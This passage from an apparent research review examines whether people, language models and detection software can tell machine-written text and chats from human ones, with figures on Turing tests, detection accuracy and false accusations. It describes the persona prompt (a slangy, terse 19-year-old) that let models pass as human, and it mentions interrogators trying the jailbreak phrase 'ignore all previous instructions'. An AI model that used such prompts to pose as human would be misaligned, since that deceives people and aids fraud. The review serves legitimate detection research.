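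The bare instruction made GPT-4's written advice much harder to detect. In conversation it was not enough to pass, although the two results are closer than they look. Win rates of 36% and 38% mean that interrogators were right 64% and 62% of the time, about the same as the AUC of 0.62 for disguised advice in Study 1. GPT-4o did worse in conversation, where interrogators caught it in 79% of games, compared with an AUC of 0.69 in the advice experiment that included it. The larger difference is that nobody tried a persona on the advice. A persona might have pushed readers' accuracy below 50% there too.

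The prompt described the character as a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, had limited knowledge of the world and didn't try very hard to seem human. Its style rules required most replies to be under five words, with some slang, no apostrophes and no full stop at the end. No experiment has tested the character and the style rules separately, so either could be responsible for most of the effect.

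Short replies may also help the model seem human by leaving little room for a revealing mistake, regardless of whether they make it sound young. A typical conversation had eight messages, about four from each side. If the model followed its instructions, an interrogator had perhaps 20 words to judge it by, compared with roughly 150 in a piece of written advice.

Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. The win rates come from new games, so lucky early results did not inflate them. But these rates measure what a model can do after someone has searched for a prompt that makes it seem human, while Kleinberg and colleagues used their first attempt.

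Giving a machine a young character with limited knowledge is an old idea. The chatbot Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy at a 2014 event at the Royal Society. OpenMind's *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* describes this as the first time a machine passed the Turing test. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object that the organisers' standard for passing was only Turing's prediction that machines would fool interrogators about 30% of the time after five minutes. They also think the character made judges more tolerant of poor answers. Tolerance helps less in a three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person the judge is also talking to.

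### Longer games

Because five minutes is short for two conversations, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each, with 205 new participants from Prolific. They used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 had a win rate of 59% and LLaMa 56%. ELIZA's win rate fell to 17%.

GPT-5's result was only just distinguishable from guessing. It can't be compared directly with GPT-4.5's 76% among Prolific workers, because both the model and the game length changed. LLaMa allows a fairer comparison, with a win rate among Prolific workers of 65% in the short games and 56% in the long ones. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time, so the extra time may have helped interrogators, but they still couldn't reliably pick out the human. Interrogators also caught LLaMa more often in the longer games within the five-minute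 study.

These were still conversations between strangers with nothing at stake. Jones and Bergen suggest testing conversations of an hour or more, which would be more informative about fraud that develops over days or weeks.

### How a machine can beat real people

According to Jones and Bergen, a machine could be chosen over real people in 73% of its games because the test measures how well a witness matches the interrogator's expectations of people and avoids matching their expectations of AI. Real people vary in how well they do this, so a machine can win most of its games by doing it better than most of the people it meets.

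Under the same assumptions, the formula that converts AUC into d′ implies that GPT-4.5, with a win rate of 73%, seemed on average 0.87 standard deviations more human than people did. Its average conversation would therefore have seemed more human than about 80% of people's conversations.

The result also means that interrogators noticed a difference and misread it, as readers did with the machine-written poems. Someone who reversed every verdict in the GPT-4.5 persona games would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen consider the objection that a machine this easy to tell apart from people has failed a test of indistinguishability. They reply that two real people could also differ this much, since one may have a more convincing manner.

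ELIZA's wins suggest that interrogators' expectations of AI affect their judgments. Interrogators picked it as the human over a real person in 31 of 133 games, although it does little more than follow simple rules. Some picked it because it seemed rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect from AI.

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Those who asked about the weather or human experience gave some of the least accurate verdicts. Jones and Bergen point out that models are trained on a lot of writing about experiences such as being in love, so they can easily produce a suitable answer.

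Interrogators were most accurate when they wrote something bizarre or tried a jailbreak, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few interrogators did either, and those who did may have been better at the task anyway. People most often based their verdicts on linguistic style, but the most reliable reasons were how the witness handled questions and whether it lacked knowledge that an AI would have.

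Students were better than Prolific workers at identifying every machine in the table. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but that can't fully explain the difference, because they did better with almost every kind of question. Jones and Bergen suggest that shared knowledge helped, because a student can ask another student about current slang or places to eat on campus. Even so, students usually judged that GPT-4.5 with the persona was the human, not their fellow student.

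The transcripts are public, and *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses 557 pairs of them to test language models as judges.

### Would the same role help people?

The comparison was not quite equal, because the model with the persona had detailed directions, while the human witnesses had only a goal. Jones and Bergen say that people might have done as well as the model if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old and use slang.

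This is close to the experiment with detailed instructions that Kleinberg and colleagues proposed. People gain little from a bare instruction, but GPT-4.5 also did badly with one, so that finding doesn't count against their proposal. Most people could also easily leave out full stops and reply in four words.

But by the signalling argument, playing a role can't show that someone is human if a model can play it too. If people played it as well as GPT-4.5 did, interrogators' accuracy in those games would rise only from 27% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

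The role also has limited use outside an experiment, because people usually have to seem human while being themselves. A 50-year-old trying to convince a bank or an employer that a message is genuine can't pose as a teenager who plays video games. A machine, however, can use whatever character works best.

### Tests that older models failed

Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result when they tried to follow Turing's instructions more closely. They invited people from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand to a laboratory, let each person play only one game, and set no time limit. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. Temtsin and colleagues also describe an earlier test with seven-minute games, in which interrogators correctly identified ChatGPT-4 nine times out of ten.

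Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other models passed, but their own data give little support to this. Their machine games lasted 14 minutes on average, and the few that ended within five minutes all produced correct verdicts. The length of a game did not predict whether the verdict was correct, but only one verdict in the machine games was wrong, so the analysis could hardly have found an effect of time there. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games are better evidence against the explanation, because they were about as long and the models still passed.

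The model and its prompt are more likely explanations. GPT-4-Turbo was older than the models that passed, and it was prompted to use formal language and make frequent grammatical errors in replies of up to two sentences, an odd mixture for a chat between students. It was also told to pose as a student at the same university as the interrogators, who could check its answers against what they knew. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt avoided most of these risks with very short, casual replies.

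Temtsin and colleagues also ran Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Interrogators were right in 16 of 37 games, or 43%. By Turing's standard, a machine does well if interrogators are right no more often against it than in this game. Interrogators were right 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with the persona, 44% against LLaMa and 41% against GPT-5. These models would roughly meet or exceed the standard, although the participants and rules were too different for a strict comparison.

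### Finland and mixed groups

Two small tests from 2026 extend the evidence to another language and to group chats. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected Finnish to be hard for a model, partly because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. Each of 36 participants sent questions to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, and compared the two answers. After at least three questions, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 mistook the model for the human and 3 were undecided.

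Segersven and Henttonen count this as a pass because accuracy did not differ reliably from guessing. That standard is easy to meet with only 36 verdicts. The share of right verdicts minus the share of wrong ones could plausibly be anywhere from about −30 to +36 percentage points. In Jones and Bergen's games, this difference was +28 points when interrogators faced GPT-4.5 without a persona. A test with 36 verdicts could easily miss a difference that large.

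In 23 exchanges, participants gave colloquial Finnish as a reason for their choice, always taking it as a sign of a human. Only 2 of these judgements were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided, because the model had usually written the more colloquial answer. Participants did better when they looked for known strengths and weaknesses of language models, although the difference was not quite statistically significant.

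Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to write a prompt that would make a language model respond credibly. The model's prompt described an ordinary Finnish student or employee aged 18 to 35 and called for incomplete sentences, small hesitations and occasional inconsistency. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the other person's answer, which removed one possible cue. Jones and Bergen had concluded that models could not easily infer how to seem human without explicit instructions. The Finnish result suggests that a newer model can write those instructions when asked, but the study did not compare the model's prompt with a bare instruction.

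Detection was easier in the group chats in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026). Seventeen people joined three-minute conversations in rooms of four, without knowing how many of the others were human. Afterwards they identified the humans with 72% accuracy. The models were small open ones that sent about 3.5 times as many messages as people did, and their messages were more than three times as long.

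The 72% needs care, because the paper also reports that only half of the participants whom people marked as human really were. Someone whose "human" marks are wrong half the time is right about as many participants as someone who marks nobody. The human judges did find about 66% of the people in their rooms, so they had some ability, but they missed the other third. (A figure caption in the paper treats "AI" as the category being detected, which would reverse the meaning of these two numbers. The text supports the reading given here.)

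### People taken for machines

When an interrogator in a three-party test mistakes the machine for the human, they also reject a real person. This happened in 479 of Jones and Bergen's 1,023 five-minute games (47%), even though the human witnesses knew they had to convince someone. The format somewhat exaggerates how often real people are mistaken for machines, because an interrogator who finds both witnesses convincing must still reject one, whereas in everyday life they could accept both.

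Judges still often mistake people for machines in tests without a forced choice. In the early two-party test that Wellyanto and colleagues summarise, interrogators made this mistake in about a third of games. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found a similar rate for speech. Human judges correctly classified 84% of dialogues between a person and a machine but only 70% of those between two people.

Judges mistook some people for chatbots even before language models existed. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest held from 1991 to 2019, rewarded the most convincing chatbot and offered a larger prize, never won, for one that fooled half the judges. The chatbots were easy to catch, but at the first contest, according to the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, three judges still took a woman answering questions about Shakespeare for a computer, one of them because she seemed to know too much. The interrogators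 who later treated a lack of knowledge as a sign of a human were using the same rule. It often works, but it can make knowledgeable people look like machines.

A financial reward may not be enough to prevent these errors. Wellyanto and colleagues tested a related problem, whether people can prove their identity to someone who knows them. In groups of three people who knew each other well, one person acted naturally, another impersonated that person, and the third, the interrogator, had ten minutes to tell them apart by text. The real person and the interrogator each won $5 if the interrogator was right, and the impersonator won $10 if the interrogator was wrong. Interrogators were right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not reliably better than guessing. Those who were wrong still reported an average confidence of 72%.

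In a second experiment, the researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro one author's personality scores, a short autobiography and relevant passages from ten years of messages. Friends and colleagues chose the model over a human impersonator in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real author over the model in 13 of 20. Both results are compatible with guessing. The prompt described the author in detail, much as the persona prompt described an invented person, and never mentioned a contest or a need to deceive anyone.

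The rules largely kept players in the all-human groups from using private knowledge. Players had to discuss set topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could lose the prize for asking unrelated personal questions.

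## Which readers and tools do better

Most people in the experiments so far had no particular practice at spotting machine text, and practice may matter a great deal. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had people judge 300 non-fiction articles, half of them machine-written. Five of the readers often used language models for writing, and their majority vote was wrong about only one article.

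### Readers who write with language models

The human articles came from eight American publications, including the New York Times and National Geographic, and had fewer than 1,000 words each. For each one, a model wrote an article with the same title and subtitle and about the same length. The researchers hired readers on the freelance site Upwork. For every article, readers judged whether a person or a machine wrote it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their judgment in a paragraph. They never learned which of their judgments were right.

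The researchers used five sets of 60 articles, which they intended to be increasingly deceptive. GPT-4o wrote the machine articles in the first set. Later sets also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, then a new OpenAI model. In two sets, the researchers altered the machine text to make it harder to recognise. Four less experienced readers judged only the first set.

| First set of 60 articles | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Average confidence |
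|---|---|---|---|
| Four less experienced readers | 57% | about 52% | 4.0 |
| Five experienced readers | 93% | 3% | 4.4 |

These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.1 for the less experienced readers and 3.3 for the experienced ones. The less experienced readers were close to guessing but almost as confident as the others. They either didn't use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. They tended to treat any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experienced readers looked for particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial".

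The researchers found the experienced group partly by luck. One of their first five readers, who edited machine text every day, was almost perfect, so they recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. All four also did well, which is better evidence than picking the top scorers from a large group afterwards. But five people is a small sample, and people who edit for a living may read more closely, so the experiment doesn't show that using a language model makes someone a good detector.

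Individually, the five judged between 79% and 96% of the 300 articles correctly, with an average of 91%. Their majority vote did better because they rarely made the same mistake. If their mistakes were independent, three or more of them would be wrong about only one or two articles in 300, which is about what happened. They also looked for different things. One noticed that the models kept using the names Emily and Sarah, at least one of which appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles. Another concentrated on whether the quotations sounded natural.

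Voting helps much less when readers do little better than guessing. The less experienced readers were right about 52% of the time, and a majority vote of five such readers would be right only about 54% of the time.

The experienced readers' vote was also right about every article in the two altered sets, although the readers were less confident about altered o1-pro text. One of the five took informal language as a sign of a human writer and so missed most of the o1-pro articles, altered or not. The same belief had helped GPT-4's disguised advice pass as human. The altered sets compared disguised machine text with articles by professional journalists, who had no reason to try to seem human.

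### Why other readers do so much worse

Experience is the clearest reason these results differ from the near-chance results elsewhere, because less experienced readers did badly on the same articles. But experience isn't enough for every kind of text. The expert readers in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* did well overall, but they were right only 50.1% of the time on Arabic tweets and 50.7% on pairs of Vietnamese Wikipedia texts, though each of these two scores comes from a single reader.

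Tweets are short, and models are trained on a great deal of Wikipedia text. A news article of several hundred words has many more clues for a reader to check, including quotations, invented names, the order of the argument and the conclusion. Dating profiles and short social media posts have few of these features, so experienced readers would probably lose much of their advantage with them.

Length may also explain why experience did not help interrogators in Jones and Bergen's live conversations. According to *Inverse Turing Bench*, which reuses those chats, how much interrogators knew about language models and how often they used chatbots had no consistent relationship with their accuracy. The persona's replies were so short that they had almost no room for an overused phrase or a formulaic conclusion.

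The two experiments also measured experience differently. Jones and Bergen asked how often people used chatbots, so someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day would count as a frequent user. Some of Russell and colleagues' less experienced readers used language models, but not for writing. Editing machine text may teach people what it looks like in a way that other uses don't.

### Training and reward

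A bonus for correct answers may make readers try harder, but it can help only if the texts contain signs that readers would notice with more effort. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiments with online profiles, a $3 bonus made no difference.

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) shows how much readers' ability to identify a machine depends on what they see. People and an early version of ChatGPT played five economic games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. The study's 647 raters compared a person's decision with ChatGPT's and tried to identify the machine's. The researchers offered every rater a bonus, so the experiment can't show what effect the bonus had.

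When raters saw only the decisions, they beat chance in just one game, the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time because ChatGPT always cooperated. In a game where both players tried to name the same planet, raters did worse than chance. When they also saw a short written justification for each decision, they beat chance in every game except the planet game. The bonus was the same either way, so it can't explain the improvement. ChatGPT's justifications were often technical and discussed expected payoffs, while people used simpler language.

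The prompt for ChatGPT began by telling it to pretend to be a person, which is close to telling it to seem human. The human players knew that other players would not see their justifications, so they had no similar incentive. The researchers also corrected typing and grammar mistakes in the human justifications, which removed one possible cue.

An older experiment combined a reward with instruction. In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) asked students on an artificial intelligence course to play a game with text by GPT-2 and another model of that period. Each ten-sentence passage began with human writing and usually switched to machine writing. Players saw one sentence at a time and tried to stop at the first machine-written one. They chose the right sentence 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

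One group received course credit for playing, whatever their score. The other group's credit depended on their score, and they also got a detailed guide to the models' typical errors. Only the second group improved with practice. The correlation between the number of rounds played and the score was 0.42 in that group and −0.06 in the first.

Players got the reward and the guide together, so we can't tell which one helped. In a later survey, having read the guide was the best predictor of a player's score, but keen players may also be more likely to read guides. Some students exploited the reward by always choosing the last sentence, which earned them points without effort, and the researchers had to remove suspicious answers.

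Both groups in the game saw the correct answer after each round, so feedback alone did not produce improvement. It did help in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, the experiment with 255 Czech speakers. Each person judged 17 pairs of roughly 100-word texts, with one text in each pair written by a human and the other by GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned people to learn the answer after each pair or to get their results only at the end.

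People with feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time, and people without it 55.5%. With feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% per trial. At that rate, someone who began at 60% would reach about 72% after ten more trials, though actual scores rose unevenly. People without feedback did not improve, and several were consistently wrong, probably because they kept using a strategy that favored the wrong answer.

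Readers tended to assume that the text that was easier to read was the human one, and feedback made them rely less on this misleading belief. Before each verdict, they said which text was easier to read. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were about 7.8 times as high when the human text was the easier one, but with feedback this ratio fell to 3.4.

People who received no feedback were less accurate when they felt more certain, which is worrying for anyone who might accuse a student based on a strong impression. This pattern disappeared among people who received feedback.

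The improvement is useful but limited. By the usual conversion, 65.1% in a forced choice corresponds to about 61% on single texts. The readers practised on only one model, and what they learned might not transfer to others. Teachers and editors rarely find out whether a person or a model wrote a text, so years of reading submissions may train them much less than a short session with known answers. The Czech experiment also used existing human texts, so it doesn't show whether feedback helps when people and models are both trying to seem human.

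### Language models as judges

Asking a language model who wrote a text used to work badly. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly this has changed. The researchers gave 72 models the same prompt and a single document, with no tools or examples, and asked who wrote the prose and who had the ideas. The answers can differ, because a person can ask a model to write up their own argument, or write a story in their own words from a model's plot. With two possible answers to each question, guessing would get each one right half the time and both right a quarter of the time.

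| Model | Both labels right | Prose | Ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 27% | 55% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 59% | 75% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 91% | 94% | 97% |

GPT-4o was hardly better than guessing, while the best current models classify nine in ten documents correctly on both questions. Most of Claude Fable 5.2's mistakes about prose were on texts where a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the text. Some of these texts are hard to classify. One collection, for example, counts a human text as AI prose even when a model changed only about 2% of its words.

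Ten models also judged a larger collection of more than 36,000 documents. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written ones, the same share as Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector. Among 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer, but the finding that general models match Pangram does little to promote it. Accuracy also remained high on stories that appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorization alone doesn't explain the results.

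Desai and colleagues sorted documents by who supplied the words and ideas, not by whether the writer was trying to seem human. *Inverse Turing Bench* is a better test of disguise. Machine judges read both transcripts from a game and had to say which witness was the person. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%, compared with 55% for the human interrogators. These figures are averages, and accuracy dropped sharply when the machine witness had a persona prompt.

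| Judge | Correct, witness without persona | Correct, witness with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Human interrogators | 69% | 40% |

The two language models had an advantage because they were newer than the witnesses and may have seen similar text in training. The people had the advantage of asking their own questions, while the models only read the transcripts. The persona still misled both kinds of judge. Stronger models are now available and might do better against the same persona.

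### Software detectors

GPTZero, a commercial detector, was the most accurate on the chats, with 89% correct, and the persona made little difference. According to *Inverse Turing Bench*, it relies on how likely a language model would be to produce each word after the words before it. A persona can change how a message sounds to a reader without hiding this kind of pattern.

The same approach failed against the rule-based chatbot ELIZA, which GPTZero identified in only 59% of pairs. Both language models identified it every time. GPTZero seems to detect the output of language models rather than machine conversation in general.

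GPTZero's accuracy also fell to 77% when it classified one witness at a time instead of comparing two transcripts. Converting its forced-choice score to single texts gives an accuracy of 81% at best, so the harder task explains most of the drop.

Detection software does better on longer texts. Jabarian and Imas compared three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, with RoBERTa, an older open-source model. Pangram did well on text altered to avoid detection and on most passages of fewer than 50 words, where the other commercial tools became less reliable. According to Chicago Booth, all three commercial tools wrongly flagged less than 1% of human text. RoBERTa was far worse, and Jabarian and Imas report that open-source tools can misclassify up to 78% of human text.

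Users can set a detector's threshold. A stricter threshold flags less human text by mistake but misses more machine text. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose first choosing the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, then comparing how much machine text each detector catches within that limit. Only Pangram met a limit of 0.5% without missing much more machine text.

Pangram's best version caught 99.3% of the machine-written articles in Russell and colleagues' study, the same share as a vote among five experienced readers. It wrongly flagged 2.7% of the human-written articles, while the vote flagged none. Pangram also did better than any of the five readers alone. The other detectors missed many more machine-written articles, especially altered ones. A panel of five readers costs $10 per article, at $2 each, so it makes sense for a serious accusation but not for moderating a busy forum.

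### How good any detector can be

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much two sources of text differ, which limits how well any reader or program can tell them apart. Any set of texts, such as all those that contain the words "Dear friend", includes some share of the machine texts and some share of the human texts. TV is the largest difference between these two shares across all possible sets. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

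The texts that a detector flags are one such set. Its hit rate H can therefore exceed its false-alarm rate F by at most TV:

H ≤ F + TV

Since H also can't exceed 1, the curve of hit rates against false-alarm rates must stay below a line that starts at TV and rises to 1. The area under that line gives the limit:

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.1, a detector's AUC can be at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. For many pairs of sources, the best possible detector would have an AUC somewhat below that, but always at least 0.55. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, the best possible accuracy on a single text is (1 + TV)/2, or 55%.

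Readers of the relationship advice scored far below this limit. Word rarity had an AUC of 0.92 with the seem-human instruction, which is possible only if TV is at least 0.6.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, argue that the limit they credit to Sadasivan and colleagues is too pessimistic when a judge has several texts from the same source. For example, someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. Each post adds a little evidence, so two collections of posts are easier to tell apart than two single posts.

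To see how fast the limit rises, suppose that the evidence from each text follows a normal curve, as before, and that the texts are independent. If TV is 0.1 for a single text, the results are:

| Number of texts | TV | Limit on AUC | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.595 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 65% |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 90% |

In Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem, the number of texts a judge needs grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between human and machine text. If a better model or disguise halves that distance, the judge needs about four times as many texts to do equally well. As long as the distance isn't zero, enough text would reveal the source.

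Their experiments support the general idea that more text makes detection easier. As passages got longer, the AUC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9. In another test, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. That increase is suspiciously large, since two independent texts would raise the AUC to only about 0.81 under the normal-curve assumption. The way the researchers built the pairs may have made the task easier.

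The theory also assumes a judge who knows exactly how likely each source is to produce any given text. Real readers and programs have to estimate this from examples, and a new model or prompt can make their estimates wrong. Texts from one source tend to repeat the same topics and habits, so a hundred posts provide less evidence than a hundred independent ones. The posts must also all come from the same source, because combining them can hide the machine's share if a person writes half and a model writes the rest.

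## Human judgement as a safeguard

Teachers, editors, employers and researchers all rely to some extent on noticing when a text came from a machine. The case for relying on their judgement has five premises:

1. People will think to ask whether a machine wrote a text.
2. They can tell, even when the machine text is meant to pass as human.
3. People who do their own writing can make themselves recognised.
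4. The remaining errors are tolerable.
5. Readers' ability keeps pace with the models.

### Do people think to ask?

In nearly all the experiments so far, the researchers told readers that a machine might have written the text, a warning they don't get in everyday life.

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested whether people consider that a message might be AI-written when nobody mentions AI. They asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you note from a close friend, a nanny application, a cover letter or feedback on a marketing project, and ChatGPT had written all four versions. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence. One group saw no mention of AI, while the others first read a description of chatbots and were told that Alex had written the email alone, had generated all of it,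 or might have done either.

| What people knew about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot generated it | −0.94 |

The scores are averages of standardized ratings, so 0 is a typical impression. People who knew nothing about the source liked Alex as much as people who believed Alex had written the email. People who knew about the chatbot judged Alex much more harshly, so indifference to AI can't explain why the first two groups liked Alex equally.

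Zhu and Molnar estimate how suspicious people were by treating an uncertain impression as a weighted mixture of the two certain ones:

p = (I_human − I) / (I_human − I_AI)

Here I is the impression under uncertainty, and p is the implied probability that a chatbot wrote the email. For people who knew that either a person or a chatbot could have written it, p was about 19%. For people who did not know this, the estimate was slightly below zero, and at most about 6% within the study's margin of error. Yet 46% of the participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

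This evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred suspicion from ratings of an imaginary sender, and the participants had nothing to lose. But a second experiment seven months later had the same result. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that 654 new participants read messages such as a dating profile and an apology for a cancelled dinner. People without information about the source again showed no suspicion, and heavy users of AI were no more suspicious than others. Experience with chatbots may help people recognise machine text when they are looking for it, but it doesn't seem to make them more likely to check.

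Book reviews show how often readers suspect AI authorship without prompting from researchers. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 reviews that gave Amazon bestsellers between one and three stars. Only 4.4% suggested that AI had written the book. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and below 6% in each of the seven other categories.

A book's subject seems to influence whether readers suspect AI wrote it, though books about generative AI may also contain more machine text. Among reviews that complained strongly about shallow content, 13.0% of those for books about AI or machine learning also blamed AI, compared with 4.4% of those for non-technical books. Two reviewers suspected AI in books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Some reviewers may not have mentioned their suspicions, and nobody knows how many of the books contained machine text, so we can't tell from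 the 4.4% whether readers were too suspicious or not suspicious enough overall.

### When the machine text is meant to pass

Once a reader does ask whether a machine wrote a text, their accuracy depends heavily on how the text was produced. When GPT-4 was told to seem human, readers of the relationship advice could judge at most about 59 to 64% of single texts correctly. In live conversation, judges picked GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt as the human over a real person in most games. These results contradict the premise that readers can recognize machine text that is meant to pass as human.

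Human readers are still of some use as a safeguard, because many people who use a model never try to disguise its writing. But if readers catch only careless users, they give little protection against fraud, where the user has the most to gain from disguise.

The premise that honest writers can show they are human through their writing is also weak. People told to seem human gained almost nothing from trying, and the signalling argument implies that a more convincing style would help them only until models copied it. A writer who is wrongly suspected therefore can't expect to clear themselves by writing differently and needs evidence from outside the text.

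### Errors when most messages are human

Suppose a reader checks 1,000 messages, 50 written by machines and 950 by people. The table compares a reader who judges 75% of each kind correctly with one who judges 59% correctly. These are the best accuracies estimated earlier for the relationship advice, 75% without the instruction to seem human and 59% with it.

| | 75% accuracy | 59% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
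| Machine messages flagged | 37.5 | 29.5 |
| Machine messages missed | 12.5 | 20.5 |
| Human messages flagged | 237.5 | 389.5 |
| Share of flagged messages that are machine-written | 14% | 7% |

Even the better reader is wrong about six of every seven flagged messages. There are 19 times as many human messages as machine messages, so a modest false-alarm rate produces far more flags than a good hit rate. In general, if b is the base rate (the share of all texts that are machine-written), H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

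bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

A more cautious reader wrongly flags fewer human messages but misses more machine messages. If the 75% reader moves the threshold one standard deviation towards answering "human", a little under 30% of their flags are correct, but they miss more than 60% of the machine messages. For nine in ten flags to be correct while the reader still catches 75% of the machine messages, the reader could wrongly flag only about 4 of the 950 human messages.

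Whether such errors are tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. If the reader only asks a follow-up question, 75% accuracy is useful, because checking the 275 flagged messages would find about 38 of the 50 machine-written ones, whereas checking 275 at random would find about 14. But if a flag leads to a failed course or a lost job, the same reader would harm about six innocent people for every guilty one.

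Readers also usually don't know the base rate, which is the share of texts that are machine-written. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that the use of AI content in scams and fraud is well documented, but systematic data on how common it is remain limited. Without a base rate, even a reader who knows their own accuracy can't work out how likely a text they flag is to be machine-written.

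### Why more readers may not help

Asking several people to judge each text works well if their mistakes are independent, because the mistakes then partly cancel out. It works much less well if the readers share the same wrong beliefs about machine writing.

Let ρ be the correlation between two readers' ratings of texts from the same source. If each reader has sensitivity d′₁, the average rating of n readers has sensitivity

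d′ₙ = d′₁ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If readers are each right 59% of the time and their errors are uncorrelated, the average judgement of eleven readers would be right about 77% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, eleven readers would reach only 62%, and no number of readers would get beyond 63%, because averaging reduces individual errors but not those that come from shared beliefs.

Even slight agreement among readers can limit how accurate a panel of them can be. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiments, readers of online profiles agreed only slightly more than chance, and individually they were right about 51 or 52% of the time. If that agreement reflects a correlation of about 0.1 in how they perceived the profiles, even an enormous panel of them would be right only about 53 to 56% of the time. The panel would give very consistent answers, but those answers would be based on beliefs that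 had little to do with who wrote the profiles.

When readers share a mistaken belief about how to recognize machine-written text, adding more readers makes their majority vote less accurate. If each of eleven readers has a 40% chance of being right about a certain kind of text, their majority vote is right only about 25% of the time, even if they judge independently. A panel may therefore agree unanimously only because a text fits a popular stereotype.

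The book reviews suggest that several readers are more useful when they find different facts than when they all dislike the same style. Eight books had at least two reviewers who accused them of being AI-written, and for four of these the accusations included concrete evidence, such as AI-generated pictures or an author who didn't seem to exist.

### The harm of false accusations

In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, the emails were identical whatever participants believed about their source. Participants who learned that Alex had used a chatbot described Alex as lazy and insincere. A writer whom readers wrongly believe to have used AI could therefore suffer the same loss of reputation as someone who did. The consequences can be much worse for students. Dolan quotes Molnar on the growing number of lawsuits against colleges that failed or expelled students over suspected AI use.

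Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested whether detection software makes more mistakes about autistic people's writing. They collected about 60,000 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and from general forums with similar posts. They ran the posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2 text. It flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autistic forums and 1.5% of the others as machine-written.

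The detector flagged short posts more often, and posts from the autistic forums tended to be shorter. Chambers and Kelley therefore repeated the test with about 33,000 posts, each cut to exactly 300 words. The detector flagged 1.7% of the posts from the autistic forums and 1.2% of the others, a difference of about five flags per 1,000 posts. Differences in word length, sentence length and how predictable the text was did not explain the gap.

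The result is statistically clear but limited. The researchers inferred who was autistic from the forum, and some of the newer posts could be machine-written. They also tested only one detector, which is now very old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current commercial tools.

It also provides no direct evidence about readers. The evidence that people mistake autistic writing for AI is anecdotal. Chambers and Kelley mention an autistic professor accused of using AI to write emails, and an admissions officer whose criteria for spotting AI essays resembled descriptions of how autistic people tell stories. These cases make the problem plausible, but they can't show how common it is.

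In many real accusations, a detector's error is hard to separate from a teacher's. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The figures don't show how many accusations began with software rather than a teacher's impression. By 2024, two thirds of American teachers used detectors regularly, so a teacher could easily see a software flag first and then find the essay suspicious.

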